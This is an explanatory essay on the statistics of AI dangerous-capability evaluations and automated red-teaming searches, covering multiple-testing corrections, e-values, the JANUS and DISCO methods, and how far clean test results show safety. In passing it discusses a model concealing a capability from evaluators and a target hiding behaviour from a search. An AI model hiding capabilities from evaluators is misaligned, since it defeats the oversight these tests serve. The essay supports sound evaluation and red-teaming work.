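Marcus is right about the principle if OpenAI chose total accuracy as its main measure before seeing the results. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Chance alone would produce that once in 32 times if the tasks were independent, but the same people did all five, so a few unusually good biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised every score. He also highlights a task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with one of 25 without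 it. That difference has a one-sided p-value of about 0.17, and he picked it from ten such comparisons.

The study was too small to support a reassuring conclusion, with or without the correction. With 25 people in each group, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, the difference has to be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects, and says that misses may do much more harm than false alarms in this kind of test. A better design would have named one main measure in advance, tested it without correction, and corrected only the longer list of secondary results.

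*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. The group with the model completed a cell-culture task sooner on average, with a p-value of 0.02. This p-value is uncorrected, since it matches the ordinary 95% confidence interval reported beside it. It would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three or more tests. Two studies are too few to establish what evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually do, but they show that readers can't assume a published p-value has been corrected for multiple tests.

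### Decoys and a holdout

An evaluator can also add tests where there is known to be nothing to find, and use their results to estimate how many false alarms the search produces. Repantis and colleagues do this in JANUS, a procedure that looks for kinds of question that a model gets wrong unusually often or rarely. They tested it on ordinary mistakes by Claude Haiku 4.5, not on hazardous abilities, but the same steps could apply to a search for conditions that unlock a skill.

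The auditor starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, JANUS measures how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the questions to make decoys, which are as common as the real properties but unrelated to the errors.

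Suppose there are $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, and that $R$ of the real ones and $D$ of the decoys have a gap above some threshold. The estimated share of false alarms among the real ones is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{R}$$

JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. It then checks the selected properties on the holdout and confirms one only if the gap has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

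In one experiment, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. It made errors on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties tested, but five of the six involved long chains, so they amount to roughly one finding. On samples from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none of the 7 properties tested on MuSiQue and none of the 41 tested on LongBench v2. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% target gave the same results in all three cases, so JANUS's decoys offered no advantage in them.

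To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that no property had a real connection to them. The table gives the share of shuffles in which each method reported at least one property.

| Data | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery only | Benjamini–Hochberg with holdout | JANUS, discovery only | JANUS with holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
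| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The holdout removed most of the false alarms for both methods, but JANUS still produced more than Benjamini–Hochberg, probably because it used few decoys. On LongBench v2 there were 41 real properties and 100 decoys. A single real property passes if its gap is larger than every decoy's, because the estimated share of false alarms is then zero. When no property has a true gap, all 141 measured gaps are similar, and the largest belongs to a real property about 29% of the time (41/141). The measured false alarm rate was a little lower, perhaps because of ties and overlap between properties. With 1,000 decoys, the measured rate fell to 9.8% before the holdout and 3.7% after it.

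A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows why the holdout helps. Out of 34 properties, 20 had a gap of at least ten points in the discovery set. One of them, a measure of how many named things a question mentioned, had a gap of 36 points and an uncorrected p-value of 0.008. With 34 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that small about a quarter of the time. The gap shrank to 5 points on the holdout.

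The correction leads to a very high rate of misses. Repantis and colleagues simulated data in which one real property raised the error rate from 40% by a known amount, using the sample sizes from their three audits. JANUS confirmed a 5-point difference in at most 1.0% of simulations, a 10-point difference in 1.5% to 3.7%, and a 15-point difference in 3.8% to 9.7%. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 37 points for two of the set-ups and 46 to 47 for the third. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore compatible with quite large real patterns.

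Most of these misses come from the small samples, which ranged from 115 to 160 questions before the split. The ten-point minimum causes more misses, because a real difference of exactly ten points will measure below ten on the holdout about half the time, however many questions there are.

An evaluator who can write more questions can use a holdout much more efficiently by reserving most of them for the prompts that do best in a first round. Suppose that one of 100 prompts really raises the score from 40% to 50%. The evaluator tests each prompt with 200 questions per arm, keeps the best five, and tests those with 800 new questions per arm. Because the new questions were not used to choose these five prompts, the Bonferroni correction only has to cover five tests. The real prompt reaches the second round about 64% of the time and then passes about 96% of the time, so the overall power is roughly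 60%. The two rounds take 24,000 answers per arm. Testing all 100 prompts with 660 questions per arm would raise the power to 65% but take 66,000 answers per arm.

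## Correcting for many tests when the search chooses as it goes

The corrections in the previous section require the evaluator to fix the list of tests before seeing any results. An automated red-teaming agent has no such list, because it generates a hypothesis from the target model's answers, tests it, and uses the result to choose what to try next.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both use the number of tests, which nobody knows until an adaptive search is over. The agent also gets its ideas from the data. If three long answers about soup make it suspect that soup questions get long answers, it needs new answers to test that. Finally, the agent tends to stop when a result looks good, which raises the false-alarm rate. If there is nothing to find, and the agent checks the p-value after every batch of answers and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the false-alarm rate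 is 5% with one batch, about 14% with up to five, and about 25% with up to 20.

Collecting fresh answers for each hypothesis deals with the soup problem. For the other problems, statisticians use a measure of evidence called the e-value, which can stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops testing.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the result of a bet. The evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The e-value is the money they have afterwards, so a large one is evidence against the hypothesis.

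Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model guesses on four-option questions and is right 25% of the time. Before each answer, the evaluator stakes half the money on the model being right, at odds that return four times the stake. A right answer multiplies the money by 2.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. If the model is guessing, the average multiplier is

$$0.25 \times 2.5 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 1$$

If the model gets six of the first ten questions right, the evaluator has $2.5^6 \times 0.5^4$, or about $15.30. If it gets only three right, the evaluator has about 12 cents left.

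If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-value reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$, so an e-value of 20 is comparable to a p-value of 0.05. Under Ville's inequality, a stronger bound holds for a series of fair bets. The chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every answer and stop at any time.

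This freedom makes the test less sensitive. If the evaluator had decided on ten questions in advance, six right answers would give a p-value of 0.02. The e-value of 15.3 is equivalent to a p-value of about 0.07, but it is still valid if the evaluator stopped at question ten because the model had just had a lucky run.

E-values also carry over to the next experiment. In an example from *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020), a first experiment gives an e-value of 3. That is too weak to report, but the next experimenter can start with $3 instead of $1. Multiplying e-values like this is valid if each new one still averages at most 1 given everything that came before. An ordinary test at the 0.05 level is an all-or-nothing bet that pays $20 if the p-value is at most 0.05 and nothing otherwise. It is the most powerful choice for a single final decision, but if the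 p-value narrowly misses 0.05, there is no money left to bet on the next experiment.

POPPER, a system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), uses e-values this way. A language-model agent works out what else should be true if a hypothesis is true, designs an experiment to test each consequence, and accumulates the evidence as it goes. This solves the stopping problem for a single hypothesis, but a red-teaming agent tests many.

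### Turning p-values into bets

Most statistical tests produce p-values, so an agent needs a way to convert them. Vovk and Wang describe a simple family of conversions:

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

The evaluator chooses $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the data. If the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of $E$ is exactly 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 0.5 × 100, or 50.

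| p-value | e-value with κ = 0.5 | e-value with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 317 |

A smaller $\kappa$ gives a larger e-value when the p-value is very small and a smaller e-value when the p-value is large. An evaluator who saw the p-value of 0.0001 and then picked the best $\kappa$ could claim an e-value of 399, but Vovk and Wang warn that the result is not a valid e-value. Averaging the formula over all values of $\kappa$ gives a valid e-value of 118.

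The conversion loses a lot of evidence. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, far below 20. But three batches of answers with a p-value of 0.01 each give 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. The multiplication is valid only if each p-value is valid given the earlier results, as *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) specifies. In practice, the agent has to send new prompts for every batch.

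### Reporting several findings at once

Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. The evaluator sorts the e-values of $K$ hypotheses from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$E_{[k]} \geq \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and reports the top $k$ hypotheses. Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate (FDR).

Suppose an agent has tested ten hypotheses with a target of 0.1. The five largest e-values are 400, 120, 40, 20 and 6, and the rest are below 1. The table shows the e-value each rank requires, with those that pass in bold.

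| Rank | e-value | Required if K = 10 | Required if K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | **100** | **400** |
| 2 | 120 | **50** | 200 |
| 3 | 40 | **33.3** | 133.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | 80 |

The procedure reports three hypotheses. If the evaluator had allowed for 40 hypotheses in advance and the agent had tested only these ten, the procedure would report just one, because the 30 unused places would count as hypotheses with an e-value of zero.

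The proof is short. Suppose e-BH reports $R$ hypotheses. Each of them has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, which means that $1/R \leq \alpha E/K$. Every false hypothesis in the report (one for which there is nothing to find) adds $1/R$ to the share of false alarms, so

$$\text{share of false alarms} \leq \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{\text{false hypotheses}} E_i$$

Each e-value in this sum averages at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the right-hand side averages at most $\alpha$.

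The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related, so this argument holds under any dependence. Benjamini–Hochberg has to divide its target by about 2.9 to give the same guarantee for ten tests. Wang and Ramdas also show that an evaluator can drop hypotheses for any reason after seeing the results, if they rerun e-BH on the rest and still count the dropped ones in $K$. A red team that drops uninteresting findings can therefore lose some of the others. In the example, without the hypotheses with e-values of 400 and 120, the one at 40 would rank first and need an e-value of 100, so e-BH would report nothing.

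The drawback is a high rate of misses. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) observes that the true FDR of e-BH is often much lower than its target, so it discards evidence it could safely have accepted. Wang and Ramdas avoid some of these misses by "boosting" the e-values, multiplying them by a factor that depends on their distribution under the null hypothesis. They say factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simplified settings.

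Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, improve on e-BH without using extra information. Their version checks every group of hypotheses that might be the false ones. Each group's average e-value must be at least the share of the report that would then be false, divided by $\alpha$. In the example, this version reports four hypotheses instead of three. If only the fourth of these were false, a quarter of the report would be wrong, so any group containing it and none of the other three needs an average e-value of at least 2.5. Even if the group also includes the five weakest hypotheses, which have e-values of zero, its average is 20 / 6, or about 3.3.

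### When the results decide how long the list is

The proof of e-BH treats $K$ as a fixed number. An agent that chooses when to stop can make $K$ depend on the e-values, and the guarantee then fails.

Suppose every hypothesis is false and the agent bets on each one. The bet on the $j$-th hypothesis pays $10j$ with probability $1/(10j)$ and nothing otherwise, so each e-value averages exactly 1. The agent stops at its first win and sets $K$ to the number of hypotheses it has tested. If it wins on the third, its e-value is 30, which is also the e-BH threshold for $K = 3$ and a target FDR of 0.1. The e-value equals the threshold wherever the first win comes, so e-BH always reports it. The chance of a win within 30 hypotheses, and therefore the FDR, is about 33% instead of 10%.

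The simplest solution is to set $K$ in advance to the largest number of hypotheses that the budget allows. With 900 queries in batches of 30, an agent can test at most 30 hypotheses. But if it spends three batches on each, it tests only ten, and every e-value has to be three times as large as it would need to be with $K = 10$. An evaluator can't easily guess the right $K$ in advance, because an agent needs few queries per hypothesis when a model's behaviour is clear-cut and many when it is noisy.

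### How DISCO runs a search

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed DISCO so that an agent can use the number of hypotheses it actually tested. In their experiments with language models, a search went like this:

1. The agent chooses a hypothesis to test, either a new one or one that it has already tested. It sees the wording of earlier hypotheses and a rough grade for the evidence behind each, but not the target model's answers.
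2. For a new hypothesis, an agent commits to a statistical test, a null hypothesis and a direction before anyone writes a prompt. These stay the same whenever the search returns to that hypothesis.
3. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of new prompts. This model sees the hypothesis and the prompts already used, but no results. Its instructions forbid prompts that simply tell the target to show the behaviour.
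4. The target answers, a program or a model acting as judge scores the answers, and the test produces a p-value. The agent converts it and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
5. The hypothesis is frozen once its e-value reaches 50 or it has had three batches. The agent can't test a frozen hypothesis again.
6. When the query budget runs out, e-BH picks the hypotheses to report, with $K$ equal to the number tested.

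With $\kappa = 0.5$, for example, a hypothesis with p-values of 0.01 and 0.002 in its first two batches would have an e-value of 5 × 11.2, or 56, and would freeze. The experimenters also told the agent to abandon any hypothesis whose e-value fell below 0.99. A first p-value of 0.4 would give an e-value of 0.79, so the agent would drop that hypothesis after one batch.

The observed $K$ is safe to use because the agent sees only rough grades. Suppose two false hypotheses have e-values of 1.5 and 30. The agent sees "moderate evidence" for both, so which one has the higher value can't affect what it tests next or, therefore, the final number of hypotheses. In the earlier example, by contrast, the agent stopped because it saw exactly which bet had won.

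The grade still reveals some information, especially when it is the top grade. DISCO deals with this by estimating how often a false hypothesis receives that grade.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

The first guarantee applies before the search starts. In its basic form, the agent learns only whether each hypothesis has reached the freezing limit, and

$$\text{FDR} \leq \alpha E_A + \bar{K} P_H$$

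Here $P_H$ is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the limit, and $\bar{K}$ is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. The false hypotheses that have stayed below the limit have an average e-value after each permitted number of batches, and $E_A$ is the largest of these averages. Madras and colleagues estimate $P_H$ and $E_A$ by simulating false hypotheses. The table gives their results for a target of 5% and at most 30 hypotheses.

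| κ | Freezing limit | Maximum batches | Grades of evidence | $P_H$ | $E_A$ | Guaranteed FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 0.006% | 1.00 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.097% | 0.82 | 7.0% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 3 | 2 | 0.26% | 0.75 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 0.056% | 5.3 | 28% |

The last row shows that giving the agent more detail raises the guaranteed FDR. With three grades, the guarantee has to cover the case where every false hypothesis falls in the upper of the two grades below the limit, where the average e-value is 5.3. An evaluator can bring the guaranteed FDR down to the target by running the final e-BH at a stricter level.

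The second guarantee applies after the search, when the evaluator knows how many hypotheses the agent tested and how each test ended. It often permits a lower threshold for reporting a hypothesis. Suppose the agent tested ten hypotheses with the settings in the third row, and six reached the limit. The chance that any false hypothesis reached it is at most about 10 × 0.26%, or 2.6%. If none did, false alarms can come only from the other four, whose e-values would average at most 0.75 if they were false. The evaluator can then run e-BH with a target of 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.75), or 0.33, and still expect at most 10% false alarms. A seventh hypothesis would need an e-value of 4.3 to be reported, instead of 14.3.

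The 10% applies only if no false hypothesis reached the limit. Madras and colleagues put the chance that one did at about 3% on average in their experiments, so the overall FDR could be as high as about 13%.

Both guarantees also depend on the distribution of the p-values when there is nothing to find. The simulations require this distribution to be known exactly, which the evaluator can usually ensure by adding a little randomness to the test. If the p-values are valid but their distribution is unknown, the first guarantee weakens to $\alpha + \bar{K}/e_{\max}$, where $e_{\max}$ is the freezing limit. With 30 hypotheses and a limit of 50, the second term is 60%. Reducing it to 5% would require a limit of 600.

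### Discovery agents with and without statistics

The experiments covered two text tasks and three image tasks. In one text task, the agent looked for dishes whose recipes are shorter when a model writes them in English than in French, against a null rate of 10%. In the other, it looked for controversial topics that a model discusses without hedging. The image tasks were about orange cats, right-handed people and whether a model can complete a symmetrical pattern. Each search used 400 to 900 queries.

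In five of the methods, the agent decided what to report without a statistical test. The table gives estimated FDRs and the average number of findings per search that were confirmed in a later check. The methods that used error control had a target of 10%.

| Method | FDR, text | FDR, images | Verified findings, text | Verified findings, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the target about its own habits | 93% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
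| Fixed categories, queries spread evenly | 70% | 67% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fixed categories, repeated samples | 63% | 59% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 45% | 51% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Investigator agent with a research log | 27% | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent followed by e-BH | 2% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Adaptive testing, e-BH with the maximum K | 1% | 0% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |

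Averaged over all tasks, the five methods without statistics had FDRs ranging from about 0.4 for the investigator agent to about 0.8 for asking the target model about itself. Madras and colleagues give the upper end of the range as 0.95, but no average in their tables is that high. Asking the target about itself was the worst on text, where more than nine in ten reported habits were false alarms.

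The model running the search also affected the FDR, but not consistently across methods. On the recipe task, adaptive red-teaming had an FDR of 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, 75% with GPT-4o and 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the investigator method, Gemini had the lowest FDR (19%) and Claude the highest (45%). An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent that is reliable with one method will be reliable with another.

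Adding e-BH as a final filter brought the FDR of the five methods close to or below the 10% target, except for self-report on images, where it was still 19%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of self-report's hypotheses were too vague to test properly. With the filter, the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average, probably in part because the agent had to save half of its queries for the statistical tests.

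DISCO found more than the filtered methods, and about 60% more than the version of adaptive testing that used the maximum $K$. Its lead over the five unfiltered methods is harder to interpret because those methods could report only a limited number of hypotheses. On the symmetry task, DISCO averaged about one verified finding per search. The investigator agent averaged more than two, though about 40% of the findings it reported were false.

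Hiding the target's answers from the agent did not seem to hurt the search. Madras and colleagues also ran a version of DISCO that showed the agent the answers and exact e-values, which weakened the guarantee. On text, this version averaged 5.3 verified findings, compared with 8.9 for the version with three grades, which hid the answers. On images, the two were nearly equal.

A much cruder rule, which reported every hypothesis with an e-value above 10 regardless of how many were tested, did about as well as DISCO. It averaged 7.9 verified findings on text and 5.9 on images, with an FDR of 1% on both. It probably worked because real patterns were common in these tasks. In an artificial test where real patterns were sparse, the rule exceeded its FDR target, while DISCO stayed within it. Searches for dangerous capabilities are likely to resemble the sparse case, where false alarms easily outnumber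 real findings.

### Checking findings without an answer key

Nobody has a complete list of a model's habits, so Madras and colleagues estimated the false discovery rates by trying to replicate each finding. They gave only the hypothesis and the task to an agent with no memory of the search, and told it to try to disprove the hypothesis as well as prove it. The agent sent 100 new prompts to the target model and ran one statistical test.

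The simplest estimate counts a finding as false if the new p-value is above 0.05. This can mislabel small but real effects as false. Suppose English recipes for some kind of dish really are shorter 15% of the time, against the null rate of 10%. With 100 pairs of recipes, the replication would succeed only about 43% of the time.

The main estimate, devised by the statistician John Storey, avoids this problem by looking at the large p-values. If a finding is false, its new p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of all false findings will have p-values above 0.5. Real effects rarely will. Doubling the share of findings with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share that are false:

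$$\widehat{\text{FDR}} = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{2 \times \#\{p_i > 0.5\}}{R}\right)$$

If an agent reports 20 findings and seven fail to replicate at 0.05, three of them with p-values above 0.5, the simple estimate is 35% and Storey's is 30%.

Storey's estimate errs in the other direction when an agent's claims are the opposite of the truth. One agent claimed that an image model completed fragmented or finely detailed patterns correctly less than 90% of the time. In the check, the model got 99 out of 100 right, giving a p-value of 1.00. False claims like this nearly always have p-values above 0.5, so the doubling in Storey's estimate counts them twice. The simple estimate and Storey's mostly agreed on average, but for the investigator agent on text they were 38% and 27%, respectively.

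Replication guards against chance findings but not against errors shared by the search and the check. The same model ran both, though it had no memory of the search when it ran the check. If the model misclassifies hedging, it will make the same error on the new answers, and the false finding will replicate. The estimated FDRs could therefore be too low for every method that relied on a model's judgement.

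### Using the method to look for dangerous capabilities

The tasks in these experiments were harmless, and the agents were looking for habits rather than skills. To search for a dangerous capability, an evaluator could use a null hypothesis such as "with this system prompt, the model solves at most 5% of these hacking exercises". But a model can write a recipe in seconds, while a hacking exercise can take it hours, and even the smallest searches used 400 queries. An evaluator who could run far fewer queries could test only a few hypotheses, or would have to use batches too small to give strong evidence.

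Errors by the judge can also cause false alarms. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model shows some behaviour at most 10% of the time, and the true rate is 8%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 11.8% of the answers. As queries accumulate, the e-value would grow without limit, and e-BH would eventually report that the rate exceeds 10% when it doesn't.

Smaller errors raise the limit on the FDR less. Wang and Ramdas show that if the e-values of false hypotheses average 1.2 instead of 1, the limit rises by the same factor, from 10% to 12%. But errors multiply in a running product, so three batches that each average 1.2 give a product averaging 1.73 and a limit of about 17%.

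Even a correct finding may hold only for one way of writing prompts. One of DISCO's verified findings is that an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. The same system wrote the prompts for both the search and the check, so the result might be different with prompts from another writer. Madras and colleagues leave this question to future work. An evaluator who wants to claim a general pattern should repeat the test with prompts from another source.

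DISCO also doesn't let an agent carry evidence over to a revised hypothesis. If an agent starts with "stews" and narrows this to "French stews" after reading the results, the new hypothesis has to start from an e-value of 1 and be tested on new prompts. This is a significant restriction for red-teaming, where agents usually make progress by refining an attack that nearly worked.

Finally, the guarantees assume that the target's answer depends only on the current prompt, not on earlier steps in the search. A fixed model that treats every conversation separately meets this condition even if it is hiding something, although the search may miss what it hides. The assumption fails if a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, or if the provider updates the model or blocks suspicious users during the search. An outside evaluator may not notice such a change, so it is safer to search a fixed version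 of the model with its memory switched off.

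## From a positive result to a decision

A search ends with a list of positive results, some of them false, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one. A developer might rerun a test, delay a release or restrict who can use the model. Some of these responses are so much more disruptive than others that one standard of proof can't suit them all.

### A sensitive screen and a strict confirmation

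Evaluators rarely have the resources to test every candidate thoroughly. They can use fewer by screening all the candidates quickly, with a threshold low enough to catch most real cases, and then retesting the positives on fresh tasks with a stricter threshold.

Suppose there are 200 candidates, of which 10 are real. A screen with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate passes 9 of the real ones and 9.5 of the others, so about half of the positives are false. A more expensive confirmation test with the same sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate then leaves 8.1 real cases and 0.1 false ones. Precision rises from 49% to 99%, and the evaluator runs the confirmation test on about 19 candidates instead of 200.

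The two stages together miss 1.9 of the ten real cases. A looser screen would miss fewer. With a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, it would pass 9.9 real cases and 38 false ones, and the confirmation would leave 8.9 real cases and 0.4 false ones. The evaluator would have to run about 48 confirmation tests.

These figures assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently. Fresh tasks don't help with a flaw that both tests share. If 3 of the 9.5 false positives came from a judge that marks wrong answers as correct when they sound confident, and the same judge marks the confirmation, those 3 will probably pass again. More than a quarter of the confirmed findings would then be false. A good confirmation therefore uses a different judge and prompts from a different writer, and has somebody check the successful transcripts for memorised answers and cheating. A claim that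 a model is concealing a capability also requires honest reference models for comparison.

OpenAI assessed its model GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found more unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The attacks on unknown flaws are hard to explain by memorisation, because nobody had published those flaws.

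### How likely a danger has to be

Confirmation takes time, and the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real. Taking precautions has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, because they are wasted if there is no danger. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Precautions are the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

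If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 9%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, 0.1%. The table applies the rule to the 200 candidates.

| Result so far | Candidates | Real ones among them | Chance that one is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Negative on the screen | 181.5 | 1 | 0.6% |
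| Positive on the screen | 18.5 | 9 | 49% |
| Positive on the screen, negative on confirmation | 10.3 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Positive on both | 8.2 | 8.1 | 99% |

At a threshold of 2%, the developer should take precautions even before testing. It can lift them if the screen is negative. If the screen is positive but the confirmation fails, the precautions should stay in place, because the candidate still has a 9% chance of being real. After a second, independent failure, the chance would be about 1%, and the developer could lift the precautions.

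Counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50 gives the total cost of each policy:

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Precautions for all 200 | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Precautions for confirmed cases only | 0.1 | 1.9 | 95 |
| Precautions for everything that passes the screen | 9.5 | 1 | 59.5 |

Waiting for confirmation costs more here than acting on the screen, although it avoids nearly all the false alarms.

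The rule assumes that precautions always work. If they prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises from 2% to about 4%. They may also be left off, even after a developer has decided to use them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapon requests did not cover exchanges with its contractors.

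The harder problem is the cost ratio, which nobody has measured. A developer who chooses the ratio after the tests can justify almost any decision. A ratio of a million, for example, would justify restricting nearly every model. If the developer states the ratio before the tests, other people can challenge it, though it may still be wrong.

### Why a 10% false discovery rate can be too strict

An FDR of 10% suits a list of findings, because it means about nine entries in ten should hold up. Researchers may spend weeks following up each entry, and readers will lose trust in a list that is mostly wrong.

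The same limit can be far too strict for precautions. In the example, 51% of the candidates that pass the screen are false alarms, well over a 10% limit. But each candidate has a 49% chance of being real, about 25 times the threshold for action. An evaluator who waited until no more than 10% of the candidates were false alarms would leave real dangers without precautions.

The FDR is also an average over the whole list, while the cost rule applies to each finding separately. Nine near-certain findings and one that is almost certainly false can together meet a 10% limit. A 5% chance that the doubtful finding is real may still justify precautions if it concerns bioweapons, but is far too low to justify publicly accusing a company of hiding something.

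Evaluators can keep two lists from the same search. One contains confirmed findings, selected to control the FDR, and the other contains every result above the threshold for a temporary precaution. If misses are harmful enough, the second list will consist mostly of false alarms, so evaluators should not report it as a list of discoveries.

### Presuming danger until the tests rule it out

The usual null hypothesis is that a model has no dangerous capability, so a test too weak to find anything favours release. An evaluator who reverses this hypothesis presumes that the model is dangerous, for example that it succeeds on at least 1% of a defined set of hazardous tasks, and clears it only if the results would be unlikely for a model that dangerous, which a weak test can't show.

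A developer usually has to clear several domains, such as biology, chemistry and computer intrusion. Suppose it declares a model safe only if every domain passes at level $\alpha$, which means that a model dangerous in a domain passes that domain's test with probability at most $\alpha$. If the model is in fact dangerous in domain $j$, then

$$P(\text{every domain passes}) \leq P(\text{domain } j \text{ passes}) \leq \alpha$$

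The chance of wrongly declaring the model safe is therefore at most $\alpha$, with no correction for the number of domains and however the tests depend on one another. This is because a dangerous model is declared safe only if it passes the test for a domain in which it is dangerous. In an ordinary search, any one of the tests can raise a false alarm, so the risk grows with the number of tests.

Testing more domains makes it harder for a safe model to pass. If a safe model has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that to 80% requires a pass rate of about 96% on each test, which takes larger tests. The argument also fails if the developer can repeat a test until the model passes, because each attempt gives a dangerous model another chance.

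### How much a clean result can show

For rare events, the reversed null has a simple form. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the 95% level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The model could still give up to 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

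The bound treats every prompt as an independent trial, but many tests contain families of similar prompts. With 25 variants of each request and a correlation of 0.1 between answers in a family, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, so the bound would be closer to 2%.

Evaluators also have to count hits and trials in the same unit. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which listed four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate of harmful answers, which is what matters to users.

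Kaur's main result concerns how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares a dangerous model, with a harm rate of $p_u$, with an acceptable one whose rate is $p_s$. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the dangerous rate. The table shows how much 520 clean prompts reduce the odds, and how many would be needed to reduce them by a factor of 100.

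| Dangerous model's harm rate | Odds multiplied by, after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 921,028 |

By the cost rule, a developer that starts from even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs to lower those odds by a factor of 100 before releasing the model. Tests of about a thousand prompts can meet that standard for harms as common as 1%, but no test that Kaur reviewed comes close for rarer ones. Kaur calculates that an evaluator limited to 100,000 prompts cannot even halve the odds for harms with rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

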